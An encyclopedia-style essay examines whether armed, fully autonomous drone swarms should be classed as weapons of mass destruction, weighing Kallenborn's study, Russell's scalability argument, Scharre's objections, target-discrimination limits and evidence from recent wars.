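# Autonomous drone swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction

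## The claim, and what counts as a weapon of mass destruction

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share an objective and communicate with one another to adjust their behaviour. Several armed forces are developing such swarms, and since 2017 researchers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether some of them are weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a category that always includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The main case for the label is *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study by the American security analyst Zachary Kallenborn for the US Air Force's Air University. Kallenborn concluded that drone swarms as a class are not WMD, but that one kind, the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), is. He argued that such a swarm could cause mass casualties and could not adequately distinguish civilians from military targets.

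Kallenborn's question about whether autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction (WMD) came from a film. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a drama of about eight minutes. An executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill, and boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. Russell presented the film that month in Geneva at a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments discuss autonomous weapons. By the end of 2018, the film had more than 70 million views. Russell said that autonomous weapons automatically become WMD "because you can launch as many as you want". Kallenborn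 quoted the remark and asked whether Russell was right.

In the first half of his study, he compares swarms with various definitions of a WMD, and he bases his classification on that comparison. In the second half, he assesses how well swarms would fill the roles that states and terrorists have given to WMD. He concludes that they would be dangerous to unprotected people but a poor strategic deterrent compared with nuclear weapons.

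### Which swarms he means

Drones form a swarm when they communicate with one another. In a 2016 test, the US Department of Defense released a swarm of 103 unarmed microdrones that made decisions collectively. The thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings in 2018 were not a swarm, because each flew a preprogrammed pattern without exchanging information with the others. Kallenborn cites the Olympic show in his main text to illustrate complex swarm behaviour, but concedes in an endnote that it was not a true swarm. He calls many drones that people direct, either live or through a preset programme, "drones en masse".

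A swarm in this sense may still have people controlling its weapons. "Fully autonomous" adds two conditions: the weapon chooses its own targets and moves by itself. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, on the border with North Korea, can pick targets but cannot move, so it meets only the first condition. To show why movement matters, Kallenborn describes a self-targeting turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which threatens hardly anyone unless it is given wheels and reaches a research station.

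AFADS are one kind of lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Kallenborn accepts the implication that any other LAWS capable of causing mass casualties could qualify as a WMD.

Kallenborn has not always kept to the restriction. In the abstract of *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter, he calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without mentioning arms or autonomy. He also notes there that Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021. That swarm located Hamas militants so that ground-launched missiles could strike them. It is not a WMD under his 2020 argument, and he has defended only that narrower claim at length.

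A swarm can also contribute to mass destruction without being a WMD itself. When drones carry a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, the agent or warhead is the WMD. In 2018 Kallenborn and the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek studied how swarms might aid or counter CBRN weapons, and they summarised the work in *Drones of Mass Destruction*, for the magazine War on the Rocks. Military planners have disliked chemical and biological weapons partly because nobody can control where they go, and Kallenborn and Bleek feared that swarms would improve that control and make the weapons more tempting. The AFADS claim raises nearly the opposite concern, that swarms with ordinary guns and explosives would be under too little control.

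### Twenty definitions

Whether such a swarm is a WMD depends on the definition, and governments have never agreed on one. The defence scholar Seth Carus, whose survey Kallenborn relies on, found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone and sorted them into six groups. The first group covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second adds radiological weapons (CBRN), and the third also adds high explosives (CBRNE). The fourth covers CBRN weapons only if they cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people. The fifth covers any weapon that does either, and the sixth covers weapons of mass "effect", which can include cyberattacks.

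Kallenborn groups definitions of weapons of mass destruction into two approaches, by type and by effect, and rejects both. A list of weapon types is easy to apply, but it does not explain why those weapons are on it, so it offers no way to judge whether a new one belongs. A definition by effect is too broad, because it would cover large conventional bombs, the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and perhaps any chemical plant whose tanks could poison a town.

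Carus preferred the United Nations wording of the 1940s, which Kallenborn dates to 1946 and which the General Assembly repeated in 1977. It covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others named. That last category seems well suited to judging new weapons such as drone swarms. Kallenborn objects that chemical and biological weapons differ enormously in how destructive they are. An assassin used ricin to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If a weapon only has to match that, he argues, then handguns and tanks are WMD and the term is useless.

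The objection is weaker than it looks, because Kallenborn does not hold swarms to the same standard. He grants that a swarm with a single armed drone would threaten few people, but sets the point aside, arguing that almost all traditional WMD can come in trivial sizes. That is a fair reply, but a defender of the UN wording can likewise say that the comparison is with what chemical and biological weapons are capable of, not their smallest use.

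*Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) does take the UN approach. Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that a swarm becomes a WMD once it is large enough to match CBRN weapons in destructive capability, whatever munitions it uses. Her argument is simpler than Kallenborn's, but it depends on how large the swarm must be, and she acknowledges that no specific threshold exists.

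### Three reasons for setting WMD apart

Kallenborn identifies three reasons why officials and scholars separate WMD from conventional weapons: degree of harm, morality and method of action. He assesses swarms against each one instead of choosing a definition of WMD.

Kallenborn argues that swarms meet the standard for degree of harm. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons can easily cause mass casualties, and a swarm can grow until it crosses whatever threshold anyone sets. His example is a swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones. As stated, the argument is too broad, since 10,000 heavily armed aircraft with pilots would cross the same threshold. The supposed difference is that a swarm can grow without a matching increase in operators, which is Russell's point about scale. Kallenborn also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, and that in 2020 there was no example of a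 true swarm attack from which to judge.

The moral reason is that nobody can use a WMD and keep civilian deaths to a minimum. Wind carries chemical and biological agents to people the attacker never targeted, and a nuclear blast is too big to confine. Kallenborn argues that AFADS share this defect because software cannot yet distinguish combatants from civilians reliably enough, though he limits this claim to the near term and says better technology might change it. Other swarms do not share the defect, since an unarmed swarm is not a weapon and one whose operators pick the targets is morally like any other long-range munition.

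A software update might make AFADS able to discriminate, but not nuclear weapons. Under Kallenborn's qualification, AFADS would then lose their moral likeness to WMD while remaining just as capable of killing thousands, a consequence he does not discuss. The drones in *Slaughterbots* already find particular people by their faces, and they are frightening precisely because they discriminate well. Russell's worry about numbers covers them, but Kallenborn's moral test, read strictly, may not.

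Swarms do not meet the method-of-action criterion. WMD harm people through disease, poisoning or radiation. The damage can continue long after the attack and requires special defences such as protective suits, vaccines and radiation detectors. A drone armed with a gun or an explosive charge kills in the same way as other guns and explosives, even if it is fully autonomous.

### Is two out of three enough?

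Kallenborn gives no rule for combining the three criteria. He concludes that AFADS qualify on harm and morality, and he leaves out method of action in the short version of his argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

There is some precedent for including a weapon that meets only some of the criteria. By his own account, radiological weapons do not easily cause mass casualties, yet they appear in the UN wording and are the R in CBRN. But the example can also be used against his argument, because if radiological weapons fail on harm, the only property he finds in every CBRN weapon is an unusual method of action, which AFADS lack.

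Landmines are a harder case. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, an army can lay as many as it can afford, and the explosive is conventional. Mines seem to pass and fail the same tests as AFADS, yet few people call them WMD. Kallenborn himself, in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, contrasts the landmine treaty with the agreements on WMD. He could answer that a mine stays where soldiers laid it, whereas a swarm can search for people, and his emphasis on self-movement suggests that answer. The distinction is reasonable, but the test would need to include it.

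Whether armed drones belong in the category depends largely on its purpose. Kallenborn acknowledges that an agency that develops gas masks and vaccines has no use for a category that includes them, but one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism might want them included. US criminal law on terrorism goes further and treats explosives as WMD, which could cover a single drone carrying a bomb and make swarming and autonomy irrelevant.

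No single body decides what counts as a WMD. Kallenborn leaves it to states to set the size at which an AFADS becomes one, and suggests 1,000 armed drones as an admittedly arbitrary starting point. States can also use the label as they like. On 15 December 2025, the White House announced an executive order designating the opioid fentanyl as a WMD, on the grounds that it is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" (Peter Beck, *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Lawfare, 2025).

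### Should anyone use the term at all?

Human Rights Watch, in *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025), warned that the fentanyl order could enable militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. Critics of the term "WMD" had raised a similar concern about Iraq. In 2003 the US government justified its invasion by the threat of Iraqi WMD. It meant chemical and biological weapons, but the term let the public imagine something closer to a nuclear bomb. Some scholars would therefore drop "WMD". Others would use only "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which specifies the weapons it covers and would exclude conventionally armed swarms.

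Kallenborn concedes that "CBRN" is more precise than "WMD" and often uses it himself. But he thinks it has most of the same problems, because it still groups a crude acid attack with a state's chemical arsenal and politicians can exploit it just as easily. The fentanyl order supports his point about politicians, since the White House justified the WMD label by likening a drug to a chemical weapon.

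Kallenborn also cites a December 2012 *Washington Post* poll of Americans about the war in Syria. Only 17 per cent thought the United States should be involved militarily. Support rose to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people, and to 70 per cent if it lost control of its stockpile. Because the questions specifically mentioned chemical weapons, he infers that the public reacts to the weapons themselves and that the worry about a misleading label is unfounded.

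The poll is too limited to support that conclusion. The pollsters did not ask another group the same question with "WMD" in place of "chemical weapons", so the figures cannot show whether the label itself adds alarm. After a decade of hearing about Iraq, respondents may also have already associated chemical weapons with WMD. Earlier in the study, Kallenborn argues that classification matters because the use of WMD changes public support for intervention, and cites the same figures as evidence. The two uses of the poll conflict, because if people respond to the particular weapon and not to the category, calling AFADS WMD would do little by itself to change how the public reacts to their use.

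Kallenborn's better argument concerns weapons that do not exist yet. People will keep inventing ways to kill one another, and a closed list gives no guidance on when to extend it because, he says, nobody has identified what the weapons on it have in common. His own account of method of action comes close to doing so, since they all kill by disease, poison or radiation. Someone who prefers the CBRN definition can adopt that as the criterion, admit new weapons that meet it, and still exclude swarms. But they cannot explain why the manner of killing should matter more than the number of dead, and Kallenborn has a point there.

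Russell brought up the resistance to the label with Kallenborn in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Kallenborn attributed it partly to the politics of Iraq and partly to inertia. He said the UN's original wording had left room for new weapons, but people had grown used to equating WMD with CBRN. He mentioned a National Defense University study that discussed his idea at length, though he did not believe the study had endorsed it. Some critics had told him that only nuclear weapons deserve the name, and he largely conceded their point about scale. He thought a million drones might do as much harm as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, but no swarm would match the largest hydrogen bombs. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the notice for a talk he gave that month, compares swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological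 weapons and "potentially low-yield nuclear weapons".

Russell was less ready to concede. He replied that a large swarm could hold a city the size of New York by killing a small, selected part of the population and staying overhead to threaten the rest, and that an attacker would gain more from an intact city than from a destroyed one. This danger is serious and has the geographical reach of a nuclear weapon, but it is a different argument for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction. It is based on how many people a weapon can coerce with little destruction. It also assumes that a swarm can pick out the right victims, whereas Kallenborn's moral case depends on a swarm that cannot.

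## How swarms are controlled, and whether they can spare civilians

Kallenborn's moral case against the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS) rests on the claim that software is not reliable enough at identifying whom it may lawfully kill. Swarm software already makes many easier decisions without human help, such as where each drone flies and which drone does which job.

### How a swarm coordinates

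The drones in a swarm send one another some of their data, such as their positions and sensor readings. Each drone's software uses these messages to adjust how the drone behaves. In the mixed swarms that Kallenborn describes, some drones search, others carry weapons and others relay messages. If a drone is lost, the rest rearrange themselves to compensate, which engineers call self-healing.

The best-known example is Perdix, the 290-gram drone that the Pentagon used in its 2016 test. Three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released the 103 drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense reported that the drones adapted their formation in flight and reorganized when the swarm lost members. The swarm had no leader, because every drone communicated with every other.

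People gave the swarm a task and left the drones to work out how to do it. A Predator, the much larger US military drone, has a pilot at a joystick. Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* pointed out that one pilot per drone would be unworkable for even a small swarm. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* compares the operator to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as watching over a field. The drones decide how to run the play but cannot change it, so the operator can predict their behaviour without steering each one.

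The test showed little beyond coordination, because the drones carried no weapons, chose no targets and faced no opponent. Kallenborn takes the student origins of early swarms as a sign that the barriers to building one are low, and Perdix did begin with students. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first Perdix drone in 2010. But scientists and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, took over in 2013, and the drones that flew at China Lake were the sixth generation. The students' work shows that amateurs can build a small, tough aircraft, but not that they can build a swarm.

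### Armed swarms in 2026

A decade later armed swarms exist, but those in public tests are mostly much smaller than the Perdix swarm, and a person still orders the attack. On 8 January 2026 US troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, launched four small drones, some of them carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, and a single operator commanded the group. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), officials called it the first live swarm attack on American soil, but the official who described it did not specify whether it had used AI. Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator* reports that the operator set the objectives and authorised lethal force, while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation and the final approach.

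RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), retelling a report in The Telegraph, describes a British test in which the software did more. Eight drones took off in Wales and found targets that stood in for an armoured column. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked the targets, and the swarm made a simulated strike once a human had given permission. Other projects are similar in size. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company Thales had begun trials with seven drones under one operator. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) described a US Army unit in which one soldier flew three linked drones.

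The larger figures are second-hand. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, summarizes a report in The Times. According to that report, at least six European companies had tested systems that let one person control 18 drones, US contractors had demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. Karpenko does not describe what people do in the larger networks. *500 Drones in a Shipping Container* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's aviation blog, also reported that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was seeking proposals for swarms of up to 500, so a swarm of that size is still a goal.

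Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, thinks the word "swarm" overstates what most current systems do. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he describes current technology as one operator running many platforms. He notes that a 2007 study predicted nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems, but one operator can now control 100.

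### More drones are not always better

Kallenborn's argument about degree of harm assumes that extra drones keep adding to what a swarm can do. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) tested how performance depends on swarm size in computer simulations of three tasks: two swarms fighting each other, one swarm searching an area while losing members, and one swarm chasing targets that scatter.

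Clark and colleagues varied the number of drones and properties such as speed, range and rate of loss, then looked for a formula that fitted all the results. To simplify the search, they used a theorem from physics. If *n* quantities involve *D* physical dimensions, such as length and time, any relation among them can be rewritten using at most *n* − *D* unitless ratios, such as the pursuers' speed divided by the targets' speed. In each task, the results fell on a fairly simple curve. Success depended on one combined quantity, which they call an effective swarm size, and in some cases success changed sharply at a break point that one would not have predicted by intuition.

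A large swarm of poor drones can therefore perform like a small one. Clark and colleagues also cite earlier findings that performance can level off or even fall as a swarm grows, for instance because its members crowd one another. In their search task, letting nearby drones share data changed how success varied with the number of drones. These results come from simplified models, and the team leaves testing them on real hardware to later research. Even so, they are evidence against a numerical threshold such as the 1,000 armed drones that Kallenborn suggests. He accepts that a proper measure must combine the number of drones with the type of weapon, but it would also need to include how well the drones communicate.

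### Why size pushes towards full autonomy

Kallenborn's claim matters only if somebody builds an AFADS, and he thinks the main reason somebody might is the size of the swarm. Each additional drone sends its operator more information. Even an operator who only decides whether to fire must monitor many sensors in a distant place while an enemy tries to interfere. Adding operators would remove much of the cost advantage, and a swarm of tens of thousands of drones could not have one operator for each armed drone. In a 2017 RAND Corporation study that Kallenborn cites, about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in the focus groups already showed signs of burnout.

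The other incentives are military. An enemy can disable a human-controlled swarm by killing its operator or jamming the link. Russia's jamming in Ukraine has made this a practical concern, and the British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents AI-powered swarms as one way to overcome jamming. Software at the scene can also fire sooner than a person who must receive the images, interpret them and send back a command.

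Kallenborn also gives several reasons why states might hold back. A coding error could turn the swarm on friendly troops, or send it across a border and bring another country into the war. Hackers could introduce errors that might be hard to find in a complex system. Military culture could also slow adoption. For example, the US Air Force, whose culture was shaped by pilots, prefers to call its drones "remotely piloted". He concludes only that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) are plausible, because some state may decide that the benefits outweigh the risks.

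The risk of overloading human operators is a strong reason to automate a swarm's movement but a weaker reason to automate its targeting. In the Perdix demonstration, one instruction directed 103 drones without letting them choose whom to attack. Operators need to hand over targeting only when the swarm has more targets than they can judge in the time available, which is far from the case when eight drones face a mock armoured column.

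An armed force could also end up with an AFADS without ever having decided to build one. In the Welsh test, one person's permission released the whole swarm. If the same procedure governed 10,000 drones, a single permission would cover thousands of separate choices, and the software would make nearly all of them. The requirements for Swarm Forge, the Pentagon programme behind the Florida test, leave room for this. They include both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Both are possible with a handful of drones, but they become harder to combine as the number grows.

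### The rake and the rifle

Whether a swarm would be indiscriminate depends on what its software can recognise. Kallenborn gives the example of a person carrying something long and thin, which could be a rifle or a rake. Rain, snow, shadow or a blurred image may hide the difference. Recognising a rifle is not enough either, because a farmer may own one and guerrillas often wear nothing that marks them as fighters. The law may also protect a uniformed soldier who is wounded or ill. The software would therefore have to judge a person's behaviour and condition as well as what they are holding.

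Kallenborn cites two roboticists who disagree about how well machines could spare civilians. Noel Sharkey wrote in 2012 that machines might be capable of some limited visual discrimination within 50 years, in "narrowly constrained circumstances". Ronald Arkin thinks robots may eventually do better than soldiers. A robot is expendable, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified. Its judgement isn't clouded by fear or anger, and it is less prone to misread a scene to fit prior expectations. It may also have better sensors, can combine more information faster, and could report violations by humans on its team.

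Kallenborn replies, persuasively, that freedom from emotion and bias helps only once a robot's judgement is close to a human's. He also says that armies would not let robots hold fire much more readily than soldiers do, because robots are valuable equipment. But in a later chapter of his study, he calls the drones in a swarm "readily disposable" and counts that among their strengths. An army willing to lose drones in an attack could also accept losing some because they waited to fire. The need for speed might still prevent this, since he also warns that careful analysis of each situation could slow a swarm down and expose it to counterattack. States may therefore leave out the careful analysis even where it is technically possible.

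The risk to civilians depends as much on where a swarm is used and what it attacks as on its software. Nobody expects civilians in the demilitarised zone where South Korea keeps its automated gun turret. Warships on the open sea are large and distinctive and have little to hide behind. A swarm that attacked only other drones would put few people at risk. Kallenborn accepts that such limits reduce the problem but doubts they solve it, because a weapon that moves by itself can leave the place where it was safe to use.

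Whether an AFADS is comparable to a nuclear weapon depends on whether its user could spare civilians where civilians are present. A nuclear weapon fired at a fleet in mid-ocean might kill few civilians, but nobody would take it off the list of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) for that reason. By that standard, Kallenborn's comparison holds even if an AFADS would not be indiscriminate at sea or in the demilitarised zone.

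Coordination adds a danger that a single autonomous drone does not pose. If scouts identify targets for the rest, the whole swarm can repeat one scout's mistake. Suppose the software is wrong one time in a hundred. If 1,000 drones each judge a target separately, about ten will attack the wrong target. If all 1,000 act on one shared judgement, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that they all will. The average number of errors is the same, but the second arrangement can produce a massacre. Sharing can also prevent errors, because several drones can check the same target from different angles. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the designers use communication to test a judgement or only to pass it on.

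Such an error could enter during a mission. The Swarm Forge requirements call for software that can adjust its "confidence thresholds" in the field, which set how sure the system must be before it classes an object as, say, a tank. Lowering a threshold produces more targets and more mistakes, and in a connected swarm the change could reach every drone.

### Is the failing permanent?

Kallenborn is inconsistent about whether swarms are inherently indiscriminate. His study's introduction suggests that they "may be inherently indiscriminate", and his shorter article for the Modern War Institute also uses the word "inherently". But the chapter of the study that makes the argument limits it to the near term.

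Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours the more cautious version. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a trial in England in June 2026 in which swarms picked out targets among trees by themselves. This looks like the limited ability that Sharkey thought might take up to 50 years, and it arrived in 14. Yet the targets in such trials are mostly military objects. According to the British Army, the AI needs thousands of images to identify objects reliably and tell friendly forces from enemy ones. Telling an enemy from a bystander is harder, and trials with mock armoured columns or inflatable tanks don't test it.

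Accounts differ on how widely Ukraine has used swarms in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls coordinated swarms a "battlefield staple" there. It describes small groups of drones that use software from the company Swarmer to attack Russian soldiers and equipment. A human sets the target, and the drones settle among themselves which will strike first and when. Tollast writes that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale, partly because he reserves the word for groups that react collectively to new situations. On either account, the drones decide how to carry out an attack, while Kallenborn's moral objection applies to letting them decide whom to attack.

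Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian bombers, came closer to autonomous targeting, using 117 partly autonomous drones with autopilot and machine-vision software. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* distinguishes a swarm from a mass launch by the drones' ability to identify targets without continuous human steering. Kallenborn requires that the drones also communicate, and Tollast calls the operation "swarm-like". The targets were large aircraft at military bases, which are among the easiest things for software to recognise and for a planner to specify in advance. Kallenborn had already made an exception for "specific pre-defined targets", so the operation's success does not refute him.

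The incident most often cited as an autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters. The panel described the weapon as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets on that occasion or killed anyone.

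Software has become good at finding some military objects, but its ability to judge a person's status remains unproven. Part of that difficulty may last, because even a sharp image cannot distinguish a guerrilla dressed as a farmer from an actual farmer. But the same disguise fools soldiers too, so if machines are compared with human judgement, as Arkin proposes, the difficulty does not show that they must always be worse. The evidence fits a current limitation, much greater for some targets than others, better than an inherent one.

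### When a swarm selects too well

Kallenborn also worries about drones that select their targets accurately, the danger in *Slaughterbots*. Although his study describes AFADS as unable to tell a farmer from a fighter, he warns that they could appeal to genocidal states, because software may be able to single out members of a group by visible signs of ethnicity.

Swarms could be accurate enough for mass murder long before they are accurate enough for lawful war, because the two uses involve different tasks and tolerate different amounts of error. Matching a face only requires comparing an image with a stored one, but deciding whether someone is a lawful target requires understanding the situation. An army that respects the law must worry about each civilian it hits by mistake, while a government bent on genocide may not care that its software often picks the wrong people.

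If swarms can select targets precisely, the moral case for calling them WMDs because they cannot discriminate is weaker. Discrimination in the legal sense means directing attacks at military targets, so a weapon that precisely picks out civilians violates it just as one that hits them by accident does. But when civilians are picked out, the violation comes from the user's choice, and better software would make the weapon more dangerous in the wrong hands. A rifle can also kill selected civilians, but it is not considered a WMD. A swarm would differ because a government or group could use it to kill a great many chosen people without needing many others willing to do the killing.

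## How many people a swarm could kill, and what could stop it

Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons are WMD because they are scalable, which in computer science means that a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google, for example, answers billions of searches a day by adding computers rather than staff. Russell applied the same reasoning to killing on the Future of Life Institute podcast. If a weapon finds and attacks targets by itself, nobody has to supervise each attack, so the number of attacks depends on how many weapons someone can buy rather than how many people they can recruit. He said that someone with a couple of hundred thousand small drones could wipe out a city or an ethnic group.

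Kallenborn makes a similar point with his example of a swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones, and he thinks the main limit on its size is the software needed to coordinate so many drones. Both arguments are about what a swarm could do if its drones reached their targets.

### The arithmetic of an attack

A rough estimate of the death toll multiplies three quantities:

deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × deaths per arrival

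The numbers below are invented and describe no real weapon. They assume that each drone that arrives kills half a person on average.

| Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones that arrive | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 200 | 100 |

The same swarm would kill 4,500 people or 100, depending only on the defences. To kill 4,500 people despite defences that stop 98% of the drones, an attacker would need 450,000 drones. The number of armed drones, which Kallenborn uses in his suggested threshold of 1,000, is therefore of little use for estimating casualties unless the defences are also known.

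The table applies the same interception rate to swarms of every size, but real defences can run out of ammunition or time. If defenders can stop at most 8,000 drones, a swarm of 10,000 gets 2,000 through and one of 20,000 gets 12,000 through, so doubling the attack multiplies the deaths by six. This is why Kallenborn expects armed forces to keep building larger swarms if they want to overwhelm an enemy's defences.

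### Would enough rifles be a WMD?

Rifles are not considered WMDs, although enough of them would exceed any casualty threshold. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines a WMD as a weapon with which one person can directly cause many deaths without an army to command or much other support. With guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, so a million rifles need a million people willing to fire them.

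That rules out rifles, but it does not so clearly rule out long-range missiles and preprogrammed drones, because nobody has to steer those after launch either. Russia's largest drone attack on Ukraine in November 2026 involved 707 drones, according to Owl Insight's monthly tally of the air war, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026). One order can already send hundreds of weapons at buildings whose coordinates somebody entered beforehand. Full autonomy would extend this to moving people whose locations the attacker does not know in advance.

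Aguirre's definition also leaves out much of the work behind an attack. Even if nobody flies the drones, crews must still transport, prepare and launch thousands of them. A nuclear arsenal needs a large organisation too, so this does not refute the comparison, but buying more drones is not enough to kill more people. The definition is still the best answer to the rifle objection, and it shifts the argument for the WMD label from the number of people killed to the number needed to carry out an attack.

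### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons, disputed the threat a month after the film came out. His article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), called the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which takes his side, quotes the four assumptions he rejected:

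- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. But he conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common. He doubted only that terrorists could get military-grade weapons and use them on a large scale.

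Russell and Aguirre, with Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Scharre's objections point by point in the same magazine early in 2018. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may have an incentive to build large drone forces, that defence is not easy, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them in a coordinated attack.

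In his closing article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. He thought the disagreement had as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. He expected non-state groups to launch more drone attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and eventually to use swarms, but he thought the attacks were unlikely to become large enough for the drones to reasonably be called WMD.

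One of his examples was an attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, and the accounts of it conflict. Kallenborn and Scharre both say 13 drones were used. Russia's defence ministry said that ten approached the Khmeimim air base and three the naval base at Tartus, so accounts that give ten may count only the drones at the air base. Turchin gives 31 and reports millions of dollars in damage. The Russian military said it destroyed or disabled every drone and suffered no injuries, while a group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed an air defence launcher worth about $400 million. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of that claim. He classes the attack as drones en masse because nothing indicates that the drones communicated with each other. In 2020 it was the only real example of either kind he could offer. It shows that a small group can attack a defended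 base with a dozen or so drones, but it is poor evidence that drones can cause mass casualties.

### What the wars since then have shown

Ukraine has since provided a far larger test of defences. Owl Insight counts 6,421 long-range drones that Russia launched at the country in November 2026, of which Ukrainian forces brought down 5,284, or 82%. The rate depended heavily on the type of drone. In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 91% of the slower drones but only 77% of the jet-powered Shaheds, Russia's faster attack drones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The jets therefore escaped about two and a half times as often. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, cites a count of 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones that the defenders did not shoot down that week.

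These are Ukraine's own figures, they include decoys, and a drone that wasn't shot down did not necessarily hit anything. Even so, Scharre was right that defences can stop most drones, and Russell's side was right that stopping them is hard, since more than 1,100 escaped in one month despite Ukraine's years of practice. Defenders also have to keep adapting. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a year in which Russia increased its attacks with both conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them.

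Drones have become the main means of killing at the front in Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Both figures come from one side in the war, but they are large even if heavily discounted. By comparison, Kallenborn says chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths.

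But people still fly most of these small drones, one at a time, which makes them conventional weapons by Aguirre's definition. The toll shows how deadly cheap drones are when a country has many pilots, but the war has not yet tested the most important part of Russell's argument, that one person could kill thousands with them.

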